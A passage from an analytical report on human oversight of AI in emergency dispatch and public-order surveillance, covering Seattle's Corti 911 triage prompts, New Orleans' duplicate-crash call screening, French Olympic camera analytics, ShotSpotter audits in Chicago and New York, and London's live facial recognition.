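4. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe. Agencies therefore adopt systems that deserved more scrutiny, and they escape responsibility for the results.

If all this is right, an oversight rule gives cover to flawed systems without making them safer.

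The trials already described support the third premise. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychology, adds that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate output as AI systems become more advanced, and that overseers sometimes introduce errors into correct output, a description that fits the Swedish overrides.

However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found evidence that oversight can work. It studied workers who screen calls about child maltreatment with the help of a risk score, at a time when a fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which suggests that oversight works better when the person has evidence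 that does not come from the AI. A dispatcher can get such evidence from the caller, but a police officer whom a city brain sends to the site of a predicted crime has very little.

The step to the fourth premise is weaker. Green presents it as following from the third, but it also assumes that agencies would have hesitated without the oversight rule. Some agencies clearly don't need such a rule to justify using AI. Hangzhou, for example, lets an AI control its traffic lights, which change far too often for anyone to approve each change. Testing the assumption would require comparing what agencies bought, and how carefully they checked it, in places with and without such a rule.

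One could also accept most of the argument and improve the rules instead of abandoning them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the European Union's AI Act, which deals with automation bias mainly by requiring that overseers be made aware of it. They doubt that awareness is enough, because system design and working conditions also cause the bias, and they want technical standards to refer to the research. Their doubt seems justified, since a plain warning made no difference in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues.

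Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. Green does not propose removing people and letting the algorithm decide. Copenhagen's experience shows why removing the dispatcher would be a poor answer. In the 2014 calls, the dispatchers recognized only ten cardiac arrests beyond the model's 772, but without them the service would have had more than twice as many false alarms and nobody to talk callers through chest compressions.

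The argument is strongest against a rule that a city can satisfy just by assigning someone to supervise the AI, and much weaker against a city that has measured how many of the AI's errors that person catches.

### Aids that have been tested, and some that need testing

Explanations and confidence markers, two obvious aids for supervisors, have done badly. Selten and colleagues gave some officers an explanation of each recommendation, and it made no difference to their trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in text, pictures and a mixture of both on retired police officers and lay people using a predictive policing tool. The mixture raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions, which is arguably worse than no effect. The Swedish confidence marker contained useful information, but dispatchers took no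 visible notice of it.

**Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's** has better support. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. A 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone did. Participants most disliked the designs that worked best, so a city should expect complaints. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a milder obstacle, an extra button between the user and a language model's answer. People consulted the model less, but this also happened on topics without the button.

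This aid suits public-order alerts well, because an operator can watch a clip and write down what it shows before seeing the AI's label. But if the AI flagged every clip, the operator already knows that it detected something, so the city should mix in some clips the AI did not flag. For cardiac arrest calls, the alert should appear at once, because waiting for the dispatcher's verdict would lose the model's ten-second lead.

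**Seeded test cases** are errors that the city plants to see whether operators catch them. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Seeding measures the operators' detection rate, which is the number an overseer most needs. If they catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. A control room can plant false labels on recorded clips, and a dispatch centre can use old calls in a simulator so that no crew is sent to a fake emergency. There seems to be no published trial of seeding in AI-assisted dispatch, and its effect on alertness there is unknown, but it would be worth doing for the measurement alone.

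Blomberg and colleagues wished they had done more **training on known errors**, though they have not shown that it would have worked. Such training could draw on a follow-up study of the Copenhagen model in use, described by Lee and colleagues, which linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. A dispatcher who knows this will not be reassured by a missing alert when the caller is struggling with Danish. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing both. To test this training, a dispatch centre could train half its staff first and compare how often each half heeds correct alerts and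 rejects false ones.

**Workload limits** have only indirect support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that people rely on a machine less blindly when they must answer to others for the decision. These findings don't establish a maximum number of alerts per hour. A city can find its own limit by planting errors on quiet and busy shifts and measuring the alert rate at which operators start to miss more of them. If detection starts to drop at 30 alerts an hour, the control room needs a second operator or a higher alert threshold before it reaches that rate.

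## Two investigated cases of AI on emergency calls

Researchers in the Copenhagen and Sweden dispatch trials recorded what happened to the patients, so they could measure what the AI added. Seattle's fire department used AI from Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen model, on live emergency calls for more than two years but had no such figures. In New Orleans, a different AI handles some repeat calls about car crashes, and a misleading headline made people think it was replacing the call-takers. The Seattle and New Orleans systems both influence decisions that a city brain's dispatch function also makes, though neither is a city brain.

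### Seattle: from checking old calls to prompting on live ones

The Seattle Times revealed the practice in June 2026. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 that let the company train its AI on real 911 calls. At first, the department used the AI only to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. Staff could review just a small share of these calls, while the AI could quickly check many more. A mistake at that stage might lead to unfair criticism of a dispatcher, but it could not change what help the patient received.

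Also in 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department in a memo that AI could introduce bias into medical calls. The officer's concerns included accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little was done to carry them out, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

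The warning was reasonable. As the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 points out, speech software does not work equally well for all accents, ages and disabilities, so a buyer has to test it on the full range of people who might call. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, later told the city council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Pace and tone vary with disability and first language as well as with how ill someone is. There is no published evidence that Seattle's prompts are biased, but the department has published no test that would rule out bias.

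The AI came to be used on live calls because of a nurse line. In 2022, the department began transferring callers with minor problems to a call centre in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses there can give advice, arrange virtual care, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

In December 2023, the department switched on live prompts to help dispatchers identify such calls more consistently. The AI listens to every 911 medical call, and when it classes one as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. It analyses only the first 30 seconds, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), which Seattle IT, the city's technology department, wrote for the council. A frightened caller may spend most of that time giving the address, so a dispatcher should treat the prompt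 as provisional.

### A mistake that the dispatcher may never hear about

A wrong alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need one, which the crew would discover on arrival, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting for hours, and the fire department may never learn of it.

This is partly because of AMR's contract, which generally penalizes the company if its ambulances don't arrive promptly. In 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from these standards and stopped tracking how long they take. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that dispatchers transfer thousands of callers a year, and that most of them still go to hospital by ambulance. The city and AMR argue that the nurse line frees ambulances for true emergencies. That may well be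 true, but most transferred patients get a later ambulance with no time limit.

Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, even though she called 911 back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear when she died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled in summer 2026. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) links the AI to a wrongful death lawsuit, but the department says the live prompts began in 2023, so they would not explain her transfer. Her case is still relevant because the contract terms that allowed a ten-hour wait also apply to the callers the AI now picks out.

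### The 50% increase that was really 32%

In a Corti press release in 2024, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the AI with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected this to 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Even the corrected figure doesn't measure whether the AI works. The extra 320 callers could be people with sore throats who used to get an ambulance out of caution, or people with early signs of a stroke, and the increase would be 32% either way. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with the AI. Scoggins described a "rapidly rising call load" in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). If the total number of calls rose by 10% over the same period, the share going to the nurse line would have risen by only 20%.

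The AI's prompts also fell short of the department's stated purpose, which was to get dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened, but still considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls next. An increase in transfers is a poor reason to extend the AI to calls where a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

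In May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had made callers better or worse off, but it should be possible to produce some. The department and the University of Washington have developed software that links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes, according to Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026). Researchers could use it to find out how many callers ended up in intensive care within a day of a nurse-line prompt, and whether this happened more often to people who needed an interpreter. They would still need AMR's records to know how long callers waited.

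### The reply that dispatchers decide

The department's main answer to its critics is that people remain in charge. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" over each call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti also says that its AI supports dispatchers and does not replace or override clinical judgement. If so, the AI only advises, which is the lowest of the three degrees of authority described in the first section.

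Because dispatchers are not penalized for ignoring the AI's prompts, they have less reason to accept prompts they doubt. But this helps patients only if the prompts they ignore are wrong. The department has not published how often dispatchers reject prompts, or what happened to callers when dispatchers accepted them.

Dispatchers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. At the council hearing, Scoggins said that tracking transferred calls is up to AMR because they are "out of our system". A dispatcher who accepts a bad prompt may therefore have no reason to doubt a similar one later.

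### Why the city's checks missed it

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city auditor's office conducted such a review of the fire department's older dispatch software, which recommends what type of unit to send (Garcia, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). Nobody assessed Corti's AI under the ordinance, even though it analyses callers' voices.

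One possible reason is that the city's technology department decides what counts as surveillance. It later ruled that the fire department technologies the auditor had been reporting on did not meet the definition, according to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. The auditor then stopped reporting on them and closed its pending recommendations. Few reviewed technologies meet the definition. In the last quarter of 2025, the city's privacy office reviewed 69 technologies and projects and classed two as surveillance, both exempt, according to Seattle IT's *2025 Fourth Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report*.

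City documents mentioned Corti before June 2026, but in ways unlikely to raise concern. *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details* (Sundberg, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the city counted Corti among its completed pilots and described one of its uses as audio analysis of non-emergency calls. By then, the live prompts had been running for 21 months. The main text of Seattle IT's April 2026 report to the council gives the wrong department and the wrong kind of call, presenting Corti as a police pilot for non-emergency calls. A table in the appendix lists it as software in current use that flags 911 calls for a nurse line.

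Corti had been advertising its work in Seattle for years, and in 2025 the fire department demonstrated the technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan, so other emergency services could learn about the AI more easily than the people whose calls it was analysing.

### What Seattle has done since

When The Seattle Times asked about the AI for its June story, the mayor's office said it was developing a public framework for the city's use of AI, including systems already in use. Lombard promised the department would be open about AI from then on. The Seattle Fire Department has since assessed a Corti note-taking app for ambulance crews, but its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) does not cover the live prompts.

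The council's public safety committee discussed the matter on 8 September (date from Westside Seattle, *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*, 2026). Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI's effectiveness, but did not immediately give details. Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wants the city to track nurse-ordered ambulances and consider setting time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already have such standards, and some automatically upgrade a response that is running late.

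These changes might protect callers more than a better model would. With a time limit and an automatic upgrade, a wrong transfer should delay the patient's care much less, whether the AI or the dispatcher was at fault. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in September 2025 and would have to agree to any change made before the contract ends. The former chair of the public safety committee and a former deputy mayor both told Beekman that they hadn't known about the 2022 exemption, which did not go through formal council review.

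In November, when the 2019 memo came to light, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete. This would be easy, because dispatchers used the nurse line without prompts until December 2023 and could do so again. A pause would also give the university's researchers a period without the AI for comparison.

### New Orleans: repeat calls about the same crash

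Many drivers may report the same crash on a busy road. If 15 of them call for a minute each, they take up 15 minutes of call-takers' time, while someone having a heart attack may be waiting for an answer. New Orleans uses a tool from the company Carbyne to screen some of these calls.

In summer 2026, the Shreveport Times ran a headline saying that New Orleans would use AI to answer 911 calls "instead of a human". The story noted that the tool would not replace dispatchers, but many readers reacted to the headline. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports the correction from the Orleans Parish Communication District, the local 911 agency. The AI can take a call only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It then checks whether the caller is reporting the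 same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or updates. If not, it passes the call to a person.

The system probably came into use in 2024. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, said in August 2026 that it had been in use for about two years, though some accounts date it to 2023.

These limits are sensible, but they leave two problems. First, a circle with a radius of 200 metres covers just over 12 hectares, or several city blocks, and anyone in it may be calling about something else. The AI therefore has to understand each caller correctly, even one who can't speak openly because an attacker is in the room. Second, a call about the same crash can contain new information. If the first caller reported a dented car and the fifth can see that a passenger has stopped breathing, an AI that checks only whether the crash is the same could treat the fifth call as a duplicate, and overseers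 should test this case before any other.

Passing the call to a person may also take time, because the AI only answers when nobody is free. Callers it passes on should keep their original place in the queue, so that talking to the AI doesn't lengthen their wait.

The evidence from New Orleans is much thinner than that from Seattle. Beekman drew on contracts, internal figures and officials' admissions, whereas the New Orleans account rests mainly on the agency's description of its own rules. The agency would need to publish a sample of checked calls to show that the system follows those rules.

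### Authority and risk in the two cities

| | Seattle | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The AI advises; a dispatcher decides on each transfer | The AI handles a matching call itself |
| **Calls covered** | All 911 medical calls | Calls near a known crash when all call-takers are busy |
| **Disclosure** | Callers not told; no public review for more than two years | The agency explained the limits after the misleading headline |
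| **Escape to a human** | A person answers from the start, but a transferred caller may struggle to get an ambulance | The AI passes on calls about anything else, possibly to a queue |
| **Measurement** | A 32% rise in transfers; no published patient outcomes | No published error rate |

The New Orleans AI has more authority, but Seattle's seems more dangerous. In New Orleans, help is usually already on its way to the crash, and a driver who gets an unhelpful answer can call again. In Seattle, a dispatcher approves each transfer, but a patient may then wait for hours without the city knowing. Judging the systems only by whether a person makes the final decision would wrongly rank the New Orleans AI as more dangerous.

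Disclosure matters in both cities, but for different reasons. A New Orleans caller who realises that the other party is a machine can insist on a person. A Seattle caller talks to a person throughout and has no reason to suspect that AI is involved. University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo pointed out to Beekman that telling callers about the AI would not give them much of a choice in an emergency. But it would give a patient who waited too long a reason to ask whether the AI had recommended the transfer.

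### How common such tools are

The Seattle case shows that a city with an AI policy, a surveillance ordinance and an auditor can still use AI on emergency calls for years without publishing any evidence of its effect on patients. It doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. The Seattle Times examined the AI as part of a wider investigation of the city's 911 system, and New Orleans attracted attention because of a bad headline. A call centre is unlikely to make the news if its AI works well or if no reporter has looked into its failures. Neither case shows whether the AI has helped or harmed callers overall, because nobody has published a comparison with similar calls handled without it.

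Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes both centres that have used AI for years and centres still deciding whether to buy it. It also covers many uses besides triage, such as transcribing or translating calls. The share of centres where AI influences who gets an ambulance is probably much smaller.

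Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, recently put AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and the Tri-Cities area has launched a similar system, according to GeekWire. Snohomish also uses an AI assistant on emergency calls.

The survey's respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. This is easy where callers dial a separate number for non-emergencies, but harder on 911, where someone first has to work out which calls are minor. Seattle's documents described Corti's AI as a tool for non-emergency calls, but its job was to help identify them.

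## Official evaluations of AI that flags public-order incidents

AI that flags public-order incidents has had more official scrutiny than Seattle's prompts on emergency calls. A committee set up by the French parliament studied camera software used around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and watchdogs in Chicago and New York examined microphones that detect gunfire. All three found that few alerts gave police anything to act on, but they learned much less about the incidents the AI missed.

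### How a scene becomes an alert

If somebody leaves a suitcase on a station concourse, software of the kind France tested turns the camera's picture into an alert in five steps.

1. A detection model picks out people and objects. Its developers have trained it on many short clips, labelling the ones that show what it should find.
2. A threshold sets how sure the model must be, or how much of something it must see. For crowding, the limit might be five people per square metre.
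3. A zone rule and a time rule narrow things down. An engineer draws a shape on the picture, and the software ignores whatever happens outside it. The suitcase might count as abandoned only after nobody has stood beside it for a minute.
4. An operator looks at the picture and decides whether the alert is worth acting on.
5. The operator or a dispatcher sends somebody.

The zone drawn on the camera image can cause errors. The image flattens depth, so a passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and shoulders over the track. If something knocks the camera, the zone no longer covers the right part of the floor, and false alarms and misses both become more common until somebody redraws it.

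Gunshot detection works similarly, but with sound. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a bang, and the system uses the differences in arrival time to locate the source. If one microphone picks up the sound half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. IFEX's *Chicago inspector general police use ShotSpotter to justify illegal stop and frisks* (2021) describes the best-known system, ShotSpotter, as a combination of AI and human "acoustic experts". These experts work for the vendor, so the human check happens before the alert reaches city staff.

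### Why most alerts are false when incidents are rare

A hypothetical city runs 10,000 cameras all day, producing 240,000 camera-hours of footage. On a typical day, 24 of those hours contain a real incident. Its AI detects 90% of the incidents and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the hours without one.

real alerts = 0.90 × 24 ≈ 22

false alarms = 0.005 × 239,976 ≈ 1,200

precision = 21.6 ÷ (21.6 + 1,200) ≈ 1.8%

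At two minutes per alert, checking takes about 41 staff-hours a day, or five people working a full shift without a break. Each camera gives a false alarm only about once every eight days, which most shopkeepers would accept, but the city has 10,000 cameras and hardly any incidents, so staff spend nearly all of that time on false alarms.

Engineers can move the threshold to get fewer false alarms but more misses, or the reverse. The figures for the lower and higher settings here are also invented, but this trade-off is general.

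| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Incidents missed a day | Precision | Staff-hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower** | 97% | 2% | 4,800 | 0.7 | 0.5% | 161 |
| **Original** | 90% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 2.4 | 1.8% | 41 |
| **Higher** | 70% | 0.05% | 120 | 7.2 | 12% | 5 |

Lowering the threshold takes about 70 extra staff-hours for each extra incident found. Raising it saves 36 staff-hours a day but misses about five more incidents. That trade-off might be worthwhile for dumped rubbish but very bad for people on railway tracks, so a city should not use one threshold for every type of incident.

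Choosing where and when to run the AI can help more than moving the threshold. Suppose half the incidents happen in 1,000 of the camera-hours, such as those at tunnel entrances at night. If the city runs the AI only during those camera-hours, at the original threshold, it gets about 11 real alerts and five false alarms, a precision of nearly 70%. However, the city would not be using AI to detect the other 12 incidents.

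### The cameras at the Paris Games

A French law of May 2023 allowed AI to analyse camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software could not identify anyone and did not keep learning once in use. By the end of 2024, the Paris police, the rail company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes had tried it at 33 events, on at most about 800 cameras. The trials cost about €880,000, according to the evaluation committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025).

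Each operator counted its own correct and false alerts, using its own criteria. The RATP figures here cover the Olympics, the police figures cover the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures cover 56 days across six events.

| Use | User | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion into a forbidden zone** | RATP | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| | SNCF | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| **Crowd density** | RATP | 305 | 41 | 88% |
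| | Police | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| **Movement in the wrong direction** | Police | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| **Abandoned objects** | RATP | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| | SNCF | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| **Fire** | Police | 4 | 3 | 57% |

Intrusion detection did well partly because the task is simple. The AI only has to determine whether a person is inside a marked area, not what the person intends to do. Crowd density is also simple to detect, but the operators often set the limit high to avoid sending staff too many alerts. For sudden crowd movements, the RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics, so its results cannot show whether the detector works.

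An abandoned suitcase is harder to detect because the software has to determine whether the owner is nearby, and the owner may be sitting down, standing behind a pillar or wearing clothes the colour of the wall. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false, mostly because the AI had mistaken station furniture, puddles or reflections for luggage. Another 81 were cleaning equipment, which left 21 alerts worth checking. More troublingly, the committee also found that the AI mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

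The committee judged fire and fall detection very unsatisfactory, despite a figure of 57% for fire, which was based on only seven alerts. The software mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise for flames. The Paris police dropped fall detection before live use because the software confused people with any object of a similar size. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person lying down. Only Cannes tried gun detection. At the film festival, the AI flagged outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose, but missed some police officers' guns.

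Even the good figures depend on what counts as correct. The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false positives, when the AI is wrong, from operational ones, when it correctly reports something nobody needs to know, such as a maintenance worker on the track. Of the RATP's 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, 1,569 were technically correct, but staff referred only 14 to the security command post. Precision is 75% if all technically correct alerts count, and 0.7% if only the referred ones do. The lower figure is too harsh, because so many police and guards were present during the Games that they were often already dealing with the incident, but it is closer to what a control room would want to know before hiring staff to answer the alerts.

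The committee included senior representatives of the police, SNCF and RATP, who approved the technical findings. Their involvement might make the committee's praise suspect, but it makes the criticisms more credible.

### What the operators did with the alerts

At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms over 12 days, or about one every 28 seconds. The city had assigned one police officer per shift to watch them around the clock. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. They left more than 11,000 untouched, and an alarm for a real emergency among those would have looked the same as the others.

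The system worked better at later events in Cannes, after the supplier raised the threshold, the city chose lower, fixed cameras, and everyone had more time to prepare. Officers found the alerts less tiring, although many were still wrong. Only one alert sent officers to a scene. It was for a weapon at the Christmas market's funfair, which was a blunt katana someone had won as a prize. One new fault occurred at the marathon, where the detector for wrong-way movement had its directions reversed and the supplier could not correct it before the race ended.

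The Comité d'évaluation counted one intervention by the Paris police that was prompted by the AI, and seven by SNCF. The police also reported that 55 alerts during the Paralympics led the command room to act, which presumably includes taking a closer look or radioing a colleague. The AI was most useful where there were too few staff to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly, as on an uninhabited island near the rowing events. SNCF did not use it in stations where nobody could have arrived in time.

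The SNCF operators who answered the alerts wanted to switch off the analysis on a camera that kept raising false ones, but the rules did not let them do so without an interior ministry official present. They could ignore the alerts, but an operator who has dismissed 50 alerts about puddles is more likely to dismiss one about a bag.

The alert also listed only the event and the camera, so an operator had to search the picture for the cause. The RATP would have liked the software to mark the location in the image. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without a marker, which is a reasonable defence against automation bias but adds time to every alert. Nobody tested the two designs against each other.

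Most of the staff liked the system anyway. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the tests to continue, and one said the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. A police officer was less enthusiastic, calling it perhaps the future but not the present. These opinions are good evidence that staff found the tool tolerable, but they cannot establish that it caught more incidents than the operators would have found alone.

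### From an Olympic test to 2030

The committee declined to recommend keeping or dropping the scheme, because the Games were so unusual and the police, SNCF and RATP had all tested the same company's software. A 2025 review by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, likewise found the results too limited to justify making the scheme permanent or abandoning it.

Parliament has extended the experiment twice. The first authorisation ran until 31 March 2025, and a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics later allowed the tests to continue to 2027. RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026) reported that parliament passed a public-order law known as RIPOST on 21 July 2026. The law extends the experiment to 2030, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group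 that opposes the technology.

The law also extends police use of the software beyond events such as concerts and matches to buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, and their surroundings. The interior minister draws up the list of these places. Authorisations last up to three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists, so La Quadrature du Net expects some to become nearly permanent.

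The government argued in the amendment that restored the measure, Assemblée nationale, *Amendement n°907* (2026), that more varied and frequent use would produce better evidence for the final evaluation. That is plausible, since Cannes improved with practice and the Olympics were a poor guide to everyday use. But longer tests do not by themselves show which incidents the AI missed, and in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net still did not know whether the evaluation committee would return.

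### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

Chicago's police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, nearly a hundred a day. They recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases (9.1%), according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The share is 10.9% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

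The vendor, SoundThinking, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector examined how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are true, and the inspector acknowledged the missing data. But even if police had found evidence at every one of the 8,346 scenes with no recorded outcome, the share of scenes with evidence would still be only about 26%. The inspector made no recommendations, but the Associated Press quoted the office's complaint that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

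Results in New York were similar, though measured differently. In June 2023, 13% of the 940 alerts that police answered corresponded to confirmed shootings, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. In the best month the city's comptroller examined, the share was 20%. Officers spent nearly 430 hours that June on alerts that were not confirmed as shootings, according to Joseph and Carrion (2024), in *New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter*. That is about half an hour per alert, whereas an operator might need two minutes to check a camera.

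The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* also found that ShotSpotter was generally meeting its contract. The contract's targets focus on avoiding missed shootings, and the vendor pays no penalty for false alarms. This gives the vendor an incentive to send an alert when it is unsure whether a sound was a gunshot or a firework. A better contract would limit both missed shootings and false alarms.

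In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) defended the company by citing a week in June 2024 when shootings in the city were 50% higher than a year earlier, and urged officials to use every available tool. That increase shows that New York had a problem with guns, but it doesn't show that ShotSpotter's microphones help to solve it. The company's better argument is that the audit used the wrong measure.

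New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register an extension of the contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, a statement from his office, mainly cites the extension's violation of the city's procurement rules, but also repeats the criticism of false alarms. The strongest check on the system therefore came from the office that handles contracts, a decade after police began using it.

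### What "confirmed by police" measures

Officers who arrive a few minutes after a bang look for a casing, a bullet hole, a victim or a witness. They may find nothing if someone fired into the air from a moving car. A firework leaves no casing either. Police record the two alerts the same way, even though the AI correctly detected the gunshot and mistook the firework for one.

New York's 13% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of ShotSpotter's precision. The true figure could be much higher, as the vendor says, but the vendor can't easily claim high accuracy either, because nobody can show that the other 87% of alerts were gunshots. A city could learn more by firing test rounds and setting off fireworks at places and times the vendor doesn't know. It could also have outside experts listen to a random sample of the recordings without knowing how the vendor had classified them.

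The share of alerts that are confirmed is still useful for budget decisions, because an officer who spends half an hour at a corner and finds nothing has lost that time whether the noise was a gunshot or a firework.

### Why misses escape the audit

Precision is much easier to audit than sensitivity because false alarms are logged, and an auditor can check a sample of the entries. A missed incident leaves no record unless somebody else reports it and then asks whether the AI detected it.

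Auditors are unlikely to find missed incidents by watching random footage. In the hypothetical city, the AI misses 2.4 incidents in 240,000 camera-hours, or one per 100,000 hours. An auditor who watched 1,000 hours would have about a 1% chance of seeing a miss.

Independent reports are a cheaper way to estimate how many incidents the AI detects. Suppose residents phone in 60 shootings that police later confirm, and the AI had flagged 45 of them. Its sensitivity for those shootings is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. This estimate is probably too high for shootings in general, because a loud shot in an open street is easier for both residents and microphones to pick up. The calculation also leaves out shots that neither picked up.

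The Comité d'évaluation had asked several times for checks on samples, but operators made them only occasionally, and the Paris police made none on their own initiative. During the Paralympics, the AI at Vaires-sur-Marne, outside Paris, detected two police patrols that had entered its zone. Nobody asked whether it had missed others until the committee did. The police then found that only those two patrols had entered, so the AI had detected both. The sample was small, but the check took little effort.

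SNCF reviewed its incident reports and found nothing that the AI should have caught. It also examined the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and concluded that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it. Strictly speaking, the AI made no mistake, but that made no difference to the passengers, so an overseer should count incidents across the whole station rather than only those inside the detection zones.

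The committee would have liked staff to stage incidents by leaving bags or walking into forbidden zones. This seems the best option. A city would learn more about which incidents the system misses from fifty staged intrusions, spread over day and night and different weather, than from months of ordinary operation. The method works less well for crowd surges, which nobody can stage safely.

### Live facial recognition in London

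London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a practice that EU law restricts. The cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The system scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the false-alert rate as 0.0003%.

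The share of alerts that were false is more informative than the rate of false alerts per face scanned, which looks low for almost any system because nearly everyone who walks past is not on the list. If every arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts, so at most about 1% of alerts were false. This is a far lower share than for the gunshot detectors or the French luggage detector. At the hypothetical city's false-alarm rate of 0.5%, scanning three million faces would have produced 15,000 false alerts.

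Matches are also easier to verify here, because officers can establish who somebody is. The published figures have two other weaknesses. They omit wanted people who walked past unrecognised, and a strict threshold would make such misses more common. A correct match is also not always useful. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch points out that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

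Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The police call this a very small sample and say the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether they are right depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a fifth were black, that result would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The force should publish the ethnic mix of the crowds it scans, or at least a good estimate, so others can repeat the test.

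The Metropolitan Police has since won a court challenge to its use of live facial recognition. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force puts the total at more than 2,100 arrests. The judgment concerns whether the police act lawfully and does not resolve the questions about misses and bias.

### The harm before anyone overrules an alert

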